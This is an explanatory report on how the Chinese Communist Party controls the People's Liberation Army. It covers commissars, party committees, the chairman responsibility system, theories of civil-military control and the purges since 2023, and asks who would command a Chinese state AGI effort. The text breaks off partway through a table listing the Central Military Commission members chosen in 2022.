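# Party control of the People's Liberation Army and military-civil fusion in Chinese state AI

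## The party, the army and the two kinds of control

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is made up of China's ground force, navy, air force, rocket force (which holds the missiles) and several smaller arms. It is the army of the Chinese Communist Party, which had soldiers more than two decades before it founded the state. PLA officers take their orders from a party organ, the Central Military Commission (CMC). The commission's chairman, Xi Jinping, is also the party's general secretary and the country's president.

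This old arrangement now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too. Developers in China and the United States are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A state AGI effort is any attempt to build AGI in which the state or the ruling party makes the main decisions. As of December 2026, China has announced no single AGI project under one command, so any answer about who would command one is an inference from how the party, the army and the companies deal with each other now.

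Much of that dealing falls under military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and capital. In AI, a university laboratory or a private software firm may also supply the army.

### Why the army belongs to the party

In the autumn of 1938 the Chinese communists were fighting Japan in an uneasy alliance with the Kuomintang, the Nationalist party that ran the government. Some communists doubted that their party had to keep its independence inside the alliance, and Mao answered them that November in his closing speech to a Central Committee meeting (Mao 1938, in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*). The speech contains the rule the party has repeated ever since: the party commands the gun, and the gun must never command the party.

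Mao had in mind the communists' alliance with the Kuomintang in the 1920s, when they had concentrated on mass movements and neglected the army. When the Kuomintang turned on them, they had little to defend themselves with. By 1938 the Kuomintang was demanding that the communists give up their troops, and Wang Ming, a rival of Mao's in the leadership, favoured a unified national defence army. Mao was also thinking of Zhang Guotao, a communist commander who had set up a second Central Committee, backed by his own troops, during the Long March of the mid-1930s. Mao told his listeners that communists must fight for military power for the party, but not for themselves. The rule therefore excluded military coups, a national army standing above the parties, and a party leader with a private army.

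After its victory in 1949, the party formally handed the army to the new state. For five years a government body held military command, and the party had no separate supreme military organ. In 1954 the party re-established its own military commission. Deng Xiaoping, who wanted party and state to be more distinct, had a state commission written into the 1982 constitution, but it did not replace the party's. Lomeli notes in *From party-army to civil-military in China* that the same people staff both commissions. She cites the political scientist David Shambaugh, who argues that as long as party and state are one and the same, putting the army under the state leaves it under the party.

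The party still campaigns against what it calls the nationalisation of the army, meaning the army's separation from party leadership. (In debates about AI, the word means a government taking over a company.) The difference between a state army and a party army would matter in practice if the party and the state disagreed. Soldiers of a state army owe obedience to whoever lawfully holds office, while PLA soldiers owe it to the party. The National Defence Law, a state statute, confirms this.

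### Who stands where

China has two hierarchies, one of the party and one of the state, and the same few people sit at the top of both.

A party congress of about two thousand delegates meets every five years, most recently in October 2022. It elects the Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members. The Central Committee elects the Politburo (about two dozen members), the Politburo's Standing Committee, the general secretary and the party's Central Military Commission (CMC). Authority formally rises from the delegates, but in practice the leaders settle the names before anyone votes. The Standing Committee, which had seven members after the 2022 congress, is in practice the country's ruling body.

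On the state side, the National People's Congress, the legislature, elects the president and the state CMC. The civilian ministries report to the State Council, which is the cabinet.

The two CMCs are in effect one commission with two names. Their membership differs only during transitions, because the party appoints members before the legislature does. The party chose its present commission in October 2022, and the legislature confirmed the state version in March 2023. The commission commands the PLA, the People's Armed Police and the militia, and it decides on strategy, equipment, senior appointments and funding. Apart from the chairman, almost all its members have been generals or admirals. By the end of August 2026, a series of purges had reduced it to Xi and one vice-chairman, General Zhang Shengmin.

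The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the Chinese army through its own departments and five regional theatre commands. The Ministry of National Defence handles relations with foreign militaries and has no command authority. Within units, political commissars share leadership with the commanders and report upwards through the party.

Since 1989 the general secretary has normally chaired the CMC. The chairman has the final say on all military matters under what the party calls the chairman responsibility system. But different people can hold the two posts. Deng chaired the commission through most of the 1980s while other men nominally led the party as general secretary, and Jiang Zemin kept the chair for almost two years after handing the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002.

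The party also draws a strict line between military and civilian affairs. No civilian in the Politburo except the CMC chairman may handle military affairs, and officers may not intervene in civilian ones. This matters for AI because the ministries that regulate technology companies report to the State Council, while the army's research and procurement offices report to the CMC. An AGI effort that drew on both would have to cross that line, and the chairman is the only civilian with authority on both sides.

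### Two ways to keep an army obedient

Any force strong enough to protect a state is strong enough to overthrow it. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* calls this dilemma the civil-military *problématique*, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. A state must limit the army's power and secure civilian control without losing protection against enemies abroad. The best-known answer comes from the American political scientist Samuel Huntington in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington held that two pressures shape every army: the threats it has to meet, and the beliefs and institutions of the society around it. He then distinguished two ways civilians can keep control.

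**Subjective control** keeps an army obedient by binding it to one civilian group, such as a ruling party, and to that group's beliefs. Kasurak (2022), in *Huntington in Canada*, quotes the formula that it makes the military "the mirror of the state". The trouble, for Huntington, is that civilians are never a single body. They are groups in competition with each other, and a group that remakes the army in its own image gains power over its rivals as well as over the soldiers. He listed three forms, according to the kind of group that does the binding:

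- a governmental institution, as when a legislature and an executive compete for the army;
- a social class, as when an aristocracy reserves the officer corps for its own sons;
- a constitutional form, as when the adherents of democracy, fascism or communism each treat their own system as the guarantee of control.

The Chinese case belongs under constitutional form, with the Communist Party as the group.

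**Objective control** keeps an army obedient by giving it professional autonomy in return for staying out of politics. Civilians decide policy, and officers run military matters by military standards. Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, reads the theory as an application of the sociology of professions, with officers in place of doctors or lawyers. Special knowledge makes officers useful, and a professional ethic stops them from using it against the people they serve.

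Huntington preferred objective control for two reasons. First, it reduces the army's power relative to all civilian groups at once, because a professional officer corps will obey any group that gains authority legitimately, so no group can keep the army for itself. Second, it produces better armies. Under subjective control, the dominant group demands changes unrelated to security, which keep the army loyal but make it less competent. Chinese soldiers, for example, once spent nearly a third of their training time on political study, according to Lomeli. Deng's reformers replaced it with specialised military training after the army performed poorly in the 1979 war with Vietnam.

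Democracies can also rely on subjective control, so the two terms do not simply mean dictatorship and democracy. Kasurak finds that subjective control has prevailed in Canada, where governments since the 1960s have largely ignored the officers' wish for a sphere of their own. He says the results have been shirking by the military and its alienation from the society it serves. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, a 1950s article that a journal reprinted in 2012, Huntington argued that the American Constitution obstructs civilian control under modern conditions, because its framers provided for such control only in the form known in the eighteenth century.

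The theory has had critics from the start. In 1960 the sociologist Morris Janowitz argued that an army living by military values alone would end up threatening civilian values and would do its own job worse. Atkinson's objection is more fundamental and more relevant to China. If a professional officer corps serves any legitimate authority, it will serve a bad one too, and Huntington gives the officers no professional duty to refuse. Atkinson compares this to the Nuremberg defendants' claim that they were obeying orders. On this view, objective control protects the ruler from the army but gives others little protection against the ruler. Subjective control does no better, since it binds the army to the ruler's own group.

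The terms are harder to apply to the PLA than to define. Lomeli, who wrote while Hu Jintao chaired the CMC, classed Mao's army as a clear case of subjective control, with party officials in army posts and generals in party posts. She argued that the PLA was moving towards objective control as it became more professional, but the purges since 2023 have cast doubt on that judgement. She also shows that a single event may reveal little about which kind of control is in place. In January 2007 the PLA destroyed a Chinese weather satellite with a missile, and the party leadership kept silent about it for almost two weeks. An outsider could see the launch as the act of a professional army left to run its own affairs, the act of a party army carrying out the leaders' wishes, or a failure of control. Andrew Scobell, a PLA specialist whom Lomeli cites, concluded that the party had intended the test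 as a deterrent signal to the United States, though the silence alone could not have shown this.

In a country with objective control, whether civilians or soldiers would command an AGI effort is a choice between two separate institutions. In China the party leads both the ministries and the army, so a military programme would still be a party programme, whereas a Pentagon programme is not a Republican or Democratic one. It remains unclear which part of the party's apparatus would make the decisions, and whether the top leaders could tell what that part was doing.

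### What it would mean to command an AGI effort

Command of an AI system covers several powers that different people may hold, so the word is less clear than it is for a regiment. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, makes this point about nationalisation, a term that it says "can obscure as much as it clarifies". The essay replaces the term with narrower questions about who holds the most advanced systems, who can authorise their release, how access is controlled and who has the final say.

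The six decisions in the table below extend those four. They were devised for this report, and no Chinese institution uses them. Custody becomes holding the weights. Release authority becomes approving training as well as release, because a government that learns of a model only when it is finished has missed its first chance to object. Access controls become the power to order use. Ultimate decision rights are too broad to check against evidence, so the table splits them in two. One is setting the aims and paying, and the other is being able to stop the system. The table lists computing power separately because a developer needs it to train a model or run one at scale.

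As an invented example of how the list applies, a private Chinese company might train a model on computers it rents from a state-owned data centre. The arrangement is plausible, since The Cairo Review finds both government purchases of computing services and the leasing of computing power in the language of China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan.

| Decision | Who takes it in the rental case |
|---|---|
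| Who sets the aims and pays | The company and its investors; a subsidised rent would make the state a part-payer |
| Who holds the weights | The company, by contract, though the data centre's staff have physical access to the machines |
| Who allocates computing power | The state-owned data centre |
| Who approves training and release | The company decides to train; for a public release it must also satisfy the state's filing and registration rules |
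| Who orders use | The company and its customers |
| Who can stop the system | The data centre on its own machines; the company or a regulator for the public service |

The state owns every computer in this example but makes only one of the six decisions alone. The state also includes separate bodies whose goals may differ. A city government or a state telecoms company may own the data centre, while the regulator answers to the central leadership. The army is involved only if it becomes a customer.

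The table's entry for stopping is the least certain. The data centre can end a training run by switching off its machines, but it cannot recall a finished model that the company has already copied to computers elsewhere. The location of the copies therefore matters as much as who owns the hardware. If the company kept its only copy of the weights on the rented machines, the data centre would have custody in practice and could stop the model for good, even if the law and the company's ownership stayed the same.

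## The case that the party controls the army from inside

The Communist Party says it controls the army through party organisations in every headquarters, from the CMC down to the company. In 2020 the Politburo approved regulations on these organisations, and officials of the CMC's Political Work Department explained them in a press interview translated by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The officials said the first task was to guarantee the party's "absolute leadership" over the PLA, and they called that leadership the soul of a strong army.

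The party holds that its organisations make the army fight better, whereas Huntington thought an army tied to one political group would fight worse. According to the officials, Xi wanted party building to become an "enhancer and power amplifier" of combat effectiveness. Party committees must prepare officers for joint command and strengthen the troops' will to fight, as well as keep everyone loyal.

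Many foreign scholars accept that the system binds the army to the party, though they often doubt that it helps in battle. Saunders and Wuthnow (2019), in *Large and In Charge*, trace an "interlocking and reinforcing" system back to the 1920s. Political commissars make sure units follow party decisions, party committees manage appointments, and discipline inspectors investigate members who break the rules. An officer who wanted to turn a unit against the party would have to deceive or win over all of them. Saunders and Wuthnow call these institutions "objective" controls and use "subjective" for officers' beliefs. In Huntington's own scheme, both count as subjective control because both belong to the same party.

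### Committees, commissars, departments and inspectors

| Instrument | Who fills it | Whom it answers to | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party committee | The unit's own leaders | The party committee one level up | Any major decision, including plans and promotions |
| Political commissar | A career officer from the army's personnel system; the CMC chairman approves senior appointments | The commissar one level up | Orders that need a second signature; promotions |
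| Political department | Uniformed specialists in political work | The unit's commander and commissar, with guidance from the political department one level up | Nothing alone; it does the personnel work for the commissar and the committee |
| Discipline inspection commission | Officers; the chairman approves the most senior | Its own line, which ends at the CMC chairman | No orders, but an investigation can end a career |

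The party committee makes a unit's major decisions. From the regiment upwards, a standing committee of about five or six leading members runs it from day to day. Its remit covers military operations, readiness and logistics as well as political work, according to *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, a Marine Corps University Press article by Major Yuhan Lim of the Singapore Army (2026). The members are the commander, the commissar and their deputies, so whoever appoints those officers also decides who sits on the committee. A company has only a party branch, and a platoon has a small group of party members.

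The commissar is normally the committee's secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. But a commander who used to be a political officer may take the secretary's post, as Qiao Qingchen did when he led the air force (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*, 2013).

Commissars serve at regiment level and above, while battalions and companies have political officers with lesser titles. The post came from the Soviet Red Army, which used commissars to watch former tsarist officers. According to Li (2022), in *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army*, the Chinese communists copied it because their own Red Army, founded in 1927, took in many men from the Nationalist and warlord armies, and the party sent representatives to watch them. Today's commissars are career soldiers. Many began in ordinary command posts, and some move back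 and forth between the two roles. According to a count Lim cites, five past air force commissars had held senior commands before taking the post, and three went on to command the air force.

The commissar has the same grade as the commander and co-signs orders. Scholars disagree about which of the two is stronger in practice. Wortzel (2024), in *The PLA and Mission Command*, thinks the commissar tends to dominate, because the commissar controls promotions, awards and the security files on everyone in the unit, including the commander. Lim reports that other scholars think the commander tends to dominate, because commanders and their subordinates outnumber the political officers when the committee votes. He considers the evidence for that view uncertain.

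Sources disagree even about the commissar's role in the commander's career. The US Army's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025) finds that the commissar has no formal role in evaluating the commander but reports on the commander's loyalty. Lim says that the commissar also comments on the commander's performance to the commander's superior. Either way, the superior hears about the commander from someone the commander does not evaluate.

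Political departments are the commissar's staff. They handle party membership, personnel, political education, public relations and psychological warfare. Battalions and companies have no such staff, so a political officer there works alone.

Discipline inspectors investigate party members, who include most PLA officers. Until Xi's reforms, the army's top discipline commission sat inside the General Political Department, which also ran the commissars, so inspectors worked for the same department as the political officers they investigated. The commission now reports directly to the chairman. *Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019) cites PLA interviewees who said this gives Xi an independent assessment of commanders, commissars and party committees, which he can use in deciding promotions. General Zhang Shengmin, the CMC's remaining vice-chairman, had been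 a commissar before he took over discipline inspection in 2017.

### One decision in a brigade

The party has a formula for how these bodies share power. The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* renders it as a division of responsibility among a unit's heads "under the unified collective leadership of the party committee". An invented example shows what the formula means in practice. Suppose that a group army, the formation above the brigade, orders one of its brigades to move to the coast for a landing exercise. Pieced together from Li, Lim and the US Army assessment, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

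1. The order reaches the brigade's headquarters. The party committee has no vote on whether to obey, because lower party organisations must obey higher ones, but it decides how to carry the order out.
2. The brigade's staff officers write a plan covering routes, timing, fuel and training.
3. The standing committee discusses the plan and votes. Its members are nominally equal, and the commander and commissar must accept the result even if they lose.
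4. The commissar approves the plan for the party, and the commander then gives the final approval.
5. The commander runs the move and the training. The commissar takes charge of political education, morale and discipline. Both answer to the committee for the result.

After the exercise, the brigade's commander reports to the commander of the group army, its commissar to the group army's commissar, and its party committee to the party committee above it. To hide inflated results, all three would have to give the same false account, and the discipline inspectors would have to miss it.

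In war, the commander can give urgent orders without a committee meeting. If an enemy missile destroyed a bridge on the brigade's route, for example, the commander could order a detour at once. Li gives the party's term for this power as the authority to command according to circumstances. The commander must later explain to the committee how he used it. The US Army assessment says that the commissar may also act alone in an emergency, while Li and Lim mention only the commander. Lim adds that the rules do not clearly define "emergency".

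That vagueness affects control as well as speed. A commander who claimed an emergency could move troops before anyone voted, and the review would come too late to stop them. Until then, the party would have to rely on the commissar and on subordinate officers refusing to obey.

If the commander is killed or disabled, the commissar may take over. According to Lim, this happened during the Johnson South Reef skirmish with Vietnam in March 1988, when the commissar of the Chinese frigate *Yingtan* replaced the captain and led the operation.

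### What keeps the overseers loyal

Li's main objection to the arrangement is that the overseers belong to the army they oversee. Commissars do not report to civilian party officials, and a provincial party secretary has no say in their careers or budgets. The army recruits, pays and promotes them, so they do well when their unit looks good. That gives a commissar a reason to cover up a commander's failures instead of reporting them. Li borrows a rule from the study of bureaucracies that people who supervise an organisation need careers outside it.

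Corruption cases support his view. According to Li, Xi's campaign caught as many political officers as officers of other kinds. Saunders and Wuthnow add that the supposed monitors took part in some of the corruption, such as the sale of promotions. They conclude that the institutions work only if the people who run them believe in the party.

Defenders of the inside-control account can reasonably reply that a commissar who takes bribes has failed as an auditor but may still refuse to join a mutiny, particularly if his money and rank depend on the party staying in power. In the hardest test on record, in 1989, some PLA units refused to move against the protesters in Beijing, as Saunders and Wuthnow note, but the army as a whole put the protests down. Party leaders responded by increasing political work among the troops.

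Taiwan offers a comparison. After fleeing there in 1949, the Nationalists blamed their defeat partly on their army's poor discipline and loyalty, and in 1950 they rebuilt their own commissar system. Allen and colleagues say that for decades the system ensured that only officers loyal to the ruling party could advance. It began to lose importance only after 1987, when President Chiang Ching-kuo, who had set it up, lifted martial law. Taiwan's political officers now teach loyalty to the state instead of a party. The army stayed with the party for as long as the party's leaders wanted a party army, and politicians brought about the change.

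Xi has tried to reduce the risk of collusion by moving officers around. When he created the theatre commands in 2016, four of their first five commanders came from other regions, while all five commissars were local. One level down, at the headquarters of each theatre's ground forces, four of the five commanders were local and all the commissars came from elsewhere. As a result, most commanders and commissars had no earlier relationship. Saunders and Wuthnow point out that a theatre commander planning something unauthorised would have had to give orders to generals he hardly knew. They think this unfamiliarity probably made the army less effective.

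### From the commission to its chairman

The CMC is the army's highest party committee, but under the chairman responsibility system it does not make decisions the way a brigade's committee does. The 1982 state constitution made the chairman responsible for all of the commission's work, but the party's constitution did not include the rule until the October 2017 congress added it. The next month, The Diplomat (2017) reported, the CMC issued a guideline on the system that demanded "absolute loyalty" to Xi himself.

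The missing line in the party constitution could have left command of the army in dispute. In *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, Snape considers a crisis during a change of leadership, when the party and state CMCs still had different chairmen and the two men disagreed. Officers could have claimed that the constitution required them to obey the state's chairman. The 2017 amendment closed that gap. Snape argues that Xi has also used the system to discredit the old practice of letting one man lead the party while another led the army.

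In practice, the rule had meant little before Xi. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao left much of the army's business to the generals who served as vice-chairmen. Hu largely approved the promotions his vice-chairmen chose, and two of these generals, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, took large bribes in exchange for posts. Mulvenon's *The Yuan Stops Here* describes how the military press began in late 2014 to promote the chairman responsibility system and contrast it with the earlier "vice-chairman responsibility system".

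Xi's changes began at his first CMC meeting in November 2012, when the commission revised its internal work rules. The text is secret, but Snape quotes a description of it from a 2018 Chinese journal article. The chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments, military budgets and the development of major weapons. He must also sign every official document issued in the commission's name. The vice-chairmen assist him and need his approval for the agenda of a commission meeting, and even for a trip outside Beijing to inspect troops.

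The 2018 description of the system is broader than the public one of a few years earlier because it includes wartime command and promotions. In 2015, Mulvenon noticed that the military press applied the system only to political work and mentioned neither.

The chairman cannot follow everything that an army of some two million does, so the system also includes ways to keep him informed and check that people obey. Party organisations must ask for instructions on important matters and report what they did. Inspectors look for units that have ignored a decision, and in 2018 the CMC sent six teams to check on the chairman responsibility system alone. Staff also select and verify reports for the leadership. Snape warns that too many requests for instructions can cause a logjam.

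### Breaking up the general departments

Until 2016, four general departments stood between the CMC and the rest of the PLA. They handled operations, political work, logistics and armaments, and together also served as the headquarters of the ground force. Their heads sat on the commission, where they represented their own organisations, and then carried out its decisions. The departments could also issue operational orders themselves. According to Li, Xi saw them as an independent layer of power that undermined the commission and bred corruption.

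In January 2016 Xi replaced them with fifteen smaller departments, commissions and offices directly under the CMC. These bodies advise and administer but, unlike their predecessors, cannot give the PLA operational orders. Xi also separated building forces from using them. The heads of the navy, air force and other services now recruit, train and equip troops, and the theatre commanders lead them in a crisis or war. Earlier commanders had done both, which made them "lords of their own estates", in a Chinese phrase that Li quotes.

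The military courts, prosecutors and auditors also left the general departments. Xi moved the auditors to the CMC in 2014. According to Saunders and Wuthnow, the auditors examined 4,024 officers at or above the level of regiment leader between 2013 and 2015. The audits led to 21 dismissals and hundreds of lesser penalties, and recovered 12.1 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion).

The commission shrank from eleven members to seven after the 2017 congress. The service commanders and the heads of logistics and armaments lost their seats, while the head of discipline inspection gained one. This left fewer members who ran large organisations of their own. Xi also strengthened the CMC's General Office, which manages the flow of information to the leaders and makes sure units carry out orders. He placed Zhong Shaojun, a longtime civilian aide, in the office with the rank of senior colonel. By 2018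 Zhong was a major general and the office's director. Saunders and colleagues call him Xi's trusted eyes and ears in the military.

These changes gave the chairman more direct command of the troops. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a 2025 study by the Berlin research institute SWP, concludes that unified party leadership now requires extreme centralisation of decisions in the chairman's hands. Kou (2017) had already argued in *Xi Jinping in Command* that the party still controlled the army, while power was moving to the party's top leader.

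The reforms were less successful at letting civilians see what the army does. The PLA still decides what intelligence and technical information to share with civilian leaders. Saunders and Wuthnow observe that the link between party and army runs mainly through Xi, and that the larger departments under the CMC can still shape the information he receives.

The rules and the reforms both suggest that the party would control a military AI programme. The chairman must approve the army's budgets, senior appointments and major weapons, so he would almost certainly have to approve a large AGI project inside the PLA. Party committees and commissars would share control of the laboratories that built it. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which links the army with defence industry, moved out of the old armaments department in 2016 and now works directly under the CMC. But the chairman would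 know only what officers and inspectors told him about the project, and few of them could judge the state of an unfinished AI model. The army's rules also apply only to the army, so they don't require a commissar to approve a model that a private company trains for itself.

### Dual command in battle

Critics say dual command makes an army slow. The US Army assessment argues that requiring the commander and commissar to agree, and then a committee to approve, can delay decisions when events move fast. A quarrel between the two leaders can damage the whole unit, and an emphasis on loyalty can discourage new tactics. The assessment advises American forces to exploit these weaknesses, for example by creating confusion that holds up a committee's deliberations. It also credits the system with strengths, including cohesion and early warning of trouble among soldiers.

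Wortzel's criticism is more about initiative than speed. He compares the PLA with armies that practise mission command, which the German army wrote into its drill regulations in 1888. Under mission command, a superior sets the goal, the resources and the deadline, and subordinates work out how to reach the goal as the situation changes. This requires officers to trust each other's judgement. Wortzel doubts that such trust can grow when a colleague keeps a political file on the commander and a wrong decision may be treated as disloyalty.

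Some Chinese officers seem to share part of his concern. In 2022 four of them published an article sympathetic to mission command in *China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's leading research academy. They quoted Engels, Mao and Xi in support, which Wortzel reads as protection against being accused of praising a Western idea. He stresses that publication in the journal does not make the idea official doctrine.

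Lim disagrees, though he defends the idea of a commissar, not the PLA's version of it. He argues that most military decisions are not urgent and can benefit from discussion and a second opinion. The PLA already lets the commander act alone on urgent ones. Written orders can prevent the confusion that two leaders might cause. He also rejects the complaint that a political overseer makes an army unprofessional. American commanders already accept limits from military lawyers and diplomats attached to their headquarters, because war serves political ends. A commissar might even help an army avoid winning battles that do nothing for its government's aims, a failure critics often find in the American wars in Vietnam and the Middle East.

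Lim's proposals concede a good deal to the critics. He would place political officers only at brigade or regiment level and above, might rank them one step below the commander, and would stop them from acting as enforcers for the party in power. These changes would remove much of what makes the commissar useful to the Chinese party, which wants someone equal to the commander and with real power over the commander's career.

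Most of this dispute rests on written rules. Neither the critics nor Lim can show how long a party committee takes to approve a plan, or compare similar units with and without a committee. The US Army assessment bases its account of the procedure mainly on Chinese regulations, handbooks and encyclopaedias from 1995 to 2004, which predate Xi's reforms. The party has since revised its regulations on political work, most recently in February 2021. *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」*, by two Taiwanese officers, Chen and Zhuang (2021), analyses the changes, but the full text was still unpublished when they wrote it. Lim's picture of how a commander and a commissar should get along comes partly from *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film that the Chinese navy co-produced.

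The evidence from practice is thin and mixed. The frigate action of 1988 shows that a commissar could command a ship in combat, but the clash was brief. In 2018 the army's newspaper reported an exercise in which trainee sergeants ran a missile battery themselves, whereas earlier trainees had only carried out an instructor's orders. The newspaper called this a baby step. A PLA source told Saunders and colleagues that many of Xi's senior appointees lacked experience and passed decisions up to their superiors. This supports the charge of weak initiative but does not show that commissars are to blame. Officers might behave the same way under a single commander if the chairman kept all the important decisions for himself and punished mistakes.

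The PLA hopes that technology will ease the problem. According to the US Army assessment, the PLA is looking at AI to speed up decisions, and Wortzel describes a broader plan in which automated systems help officers follow central orders. If the systems worked, the party could have faster decisions without giving its officers more independence. But Wortzel expects conflict between the party's system of control and the officers who want mission command. He also warns that an enemy could jam or hack the systems.

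## Professional army or personal rule: rival accounts and the purges since 2023

The party's organisations inside the PLA are meant to find corrupt or disloyal officers early. The six officers who joined Xi on the CMC in October 2022 had each spent decades working among party committees, commissars and inspectors. By the end of August 2026, five of the six had lost their seats. Their fall could mean that the party controls its army very firmly, or that its ordinary controls had been failing for years.

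Long before these purges, scholars disagreed about what kind of control China has over its army. Several reject the idea that the party simply binds the army to itself, or think it was true only in the past. They would disagree about how a leader would act if he came to distrust his generals, so the purges offer a rough test of their accounts.

### A shared elite, a bargain or a profession

Huntington's concept of subjective control assumes two sides, a civilian group and an army it must keep obedient. In "The Party in Uniform" (1982), the political scientists Amos Perlmutter and William LeoGrande argued that communist countries instead had a single "dual elite", whose members held rank in the party and the army at once. They saw no sense in asking whether these people represented the party in the army or the army in the party, since they did both. In their account, the army obeyed the party,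 but the party left it some room to run its own affairs because the country needed a competent defence.

Perlmutter and LeoGrande divided party-army relations into three types by how much autonomy the army had, from fusion (the least) through symbiosis to coalition (the most). They placed the China of their day under symbiosis. Its leaders moved easily between civilian and military posts, and Mao and Deng could rely on generals who had fought beside them before 1949.

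That generation left office in the 1980s and 1990s. The generals who followed had spent their whole careers in uniform, and neither Jiang Zemin nor Hu Jintao had served in the PLA. Ellis Joffe and James Mulvenon argued that the army still obeyed these civilians, but expected in return a large say over its budget, weapons, schools and promotions. Civilian leaders had to be careful about interfering in any of these. When the party ordered the PLA to give up its commercial businesses in 1998, the order caused considerable friction, and the party won the army's consent with a large increase in the military budget.

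Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, concluded from the Soviet Union and East Germany that subjective control can turn into objective control over time, which Huntington's scheme does not allow for. In the early 1920s the Soviet party watched its officers much as Huntington supposed. As the officers came to share the regime's values, political officers and line officers (those who command troops) grew closer, and the party relied increasingly on something like objective control. In East Germany the two groups had never been as hostile to each other as Huntington expected.

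Li Nan, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thinks China has reached a similar outcome for less flattering reasons. Writing for ORCA, an Indian research organisation, before the latest round of purges, he examined three ways Xi might control the army and found two of them weak. One of the weak ones is the commissars, whose careers depend on the army they watch. Li thinks the party keeps them largely for their symbolic value. The party credits its political work for the surrender of 1.5 million Nationalist soldiers to the communists in the civil war.

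Personal ties are the other weak means of control. Xi spent only three years in the PLA, as an aide to a defence minister, and never commanded a unit. In 2012 he appointed Fang Fenghui to run the general staff and Zhang Yang to run the political department, then the two most important jobs in the army, and both came under investigation five years later. The defence minister and Rocket Force commanders he had appointed by 2023 lost their posts within months. Li reasons from these cases that a leader with good sources among the officers would have known the men better.

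That leaves what Li calls objective control, which means keeping officers busy with their professional work. He notes that major commentaries in the army's newspaper open with a paragraph on the party's absolute leadership and then turn to realistic combat training. He regards the opening paragraph as nominal. He adds that for decades the party has not asked the PLA to take part in leadership struggles. Li also disputes the common claim that the PLA is becoming Xi's personal army, arguing that officers profess loyalty to Xi because he decides promotions and the budget. He expects that if rivals seriously challenged Xi, officers would hold back and then follow the winner.

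Like Li, many specialists use the term "objective control" for China, and it has become the usual label since the country's officers became career professionals. But it fits only half of the exchange Huntington described, in which officers stay out of politics and receive autonomy in return. PLA officers may stay out of factional fights, but the chairman and the party committees decide so much that it is hard to see what autonomy the officers received.

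Applying the label to China also leaves out Huntington's explanation for it. He expected an army's professionalism to depend partly on how far the prevailing ideology tolerates a separate military outlook. He thought totalitarian states, which press a single ideology on everyone, would tend to have armies with little political power and low professionalism. A scholar who classifies China as a case of objective control should therefore explain either how the party's ideology loosened its hold on officers or why Huntington was wrong about the connection. Many use the term only to mean that officers train hard and avoid politics, and so risk mistaking a habit of the Jiang and Hu years for a settled arrangement.

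None of these scholars tried to forecast a purge on this scale, so the table gives what one would reasonably expect from each account.

| Account | What a leader who distrusts his generals would do | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Party organisations bind the army | Find offenders through commissars and inspectors, replace them, keep the posts filled | Overseers fall as readily as commanders |
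| One elite (Perlmutter and LeoGrande) | Handle it as a quarrel inside the party, and remove connected civilians too | A purge that touches only soldiers |
| Conditional obedience (Joffe and Mulvenon) | Bargain, and leave promotions largely to the army | A purge without concessions that meets no resistance |
| Shared values (Herspring) | Seldom need to purge at all | Repeated charges of disloyalty |
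| Professional control (Li) | Punish corruption and leave competent commanders to their work | Political charges; empty command posts |

### From the Rocket Force to the commission

The present purge began in the Rocket Force. On 31 July 2023 Xi replaced its commander and commissar with outsiders from the navy and the air force. Within weeks the defence minister, General Li Shangfu, disappeared from public view. He had become minister only in March, after five years in charge of buying the army's weapons. In October the legislature removed him as minister and from the state CMC. His successor, Admiral Dong Jun, did not receive a seat on the commission.

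In June 2024 the Politburo expelled Li Shangfu and his predecessor as defence minister, Wei Fenghe, from the party. Wei had earlier commanded the Rocket Force. Courts sentenced both men to death in May 2026, as reported in Confirmado's *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026). The judges found that Wei had taken bribes and that Li had taken and paid them.

Until November 2024, the known cases mostly involved missiles and procurement, where large sums change hands. That month the defence ministry announced an investigation of Admiral Miao Hua, the army's most senior political officer and head of the CMC's Political Work Department, which handled other officers' appointments. He left the state CMC in June 2025.

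On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers. They included General He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the CMC and member of the Politburo, and Wang Houbin, the naval officer whom Xi had put in command of the Rocket Force in 2023 after the first scandal there. Four of the nine were political officers: Miao, his executive deputy, and the commissars of the ground force and the navy. The Central Committee's Fourth Plenum, a full meeting of the committee, closed on 23 October and made Zhang Shengmin a CMC vice-chairman in He's place.

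The purge next reached General Zhang Youxia, the best-known officer in the PLA, and General Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff. Investigations of both men became public in January 2026 (CNA, *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission*, 2026). Zhang was the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, ranked second only to Xi, and one of the few Chinese generals with combat experience. Zhang's father and Xi's had fought together in the civil war, and outsiders had long counted Zhang as Xi's ally.

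The formal steps took nine months. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed Zhang and Liu from the state CMC. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) noted that the party had not yet publicly stripped them of their seats on its own commission. For a few weeks the official membership of the two commissions differed, although the two generals clearly no longer held power. On 21 September the Politburo expelled both from the party, and by then the CMC had dismissed them from the army.

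Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators found the two had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and helped others get promoted in return for huge bribes. Military prosecutors took over the criminal cases. The announcement gave no sums, dates or names of people who had paid, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the case concerned money and how much politics.

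| Member of the party CMC chosen in October 2022 | Main job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
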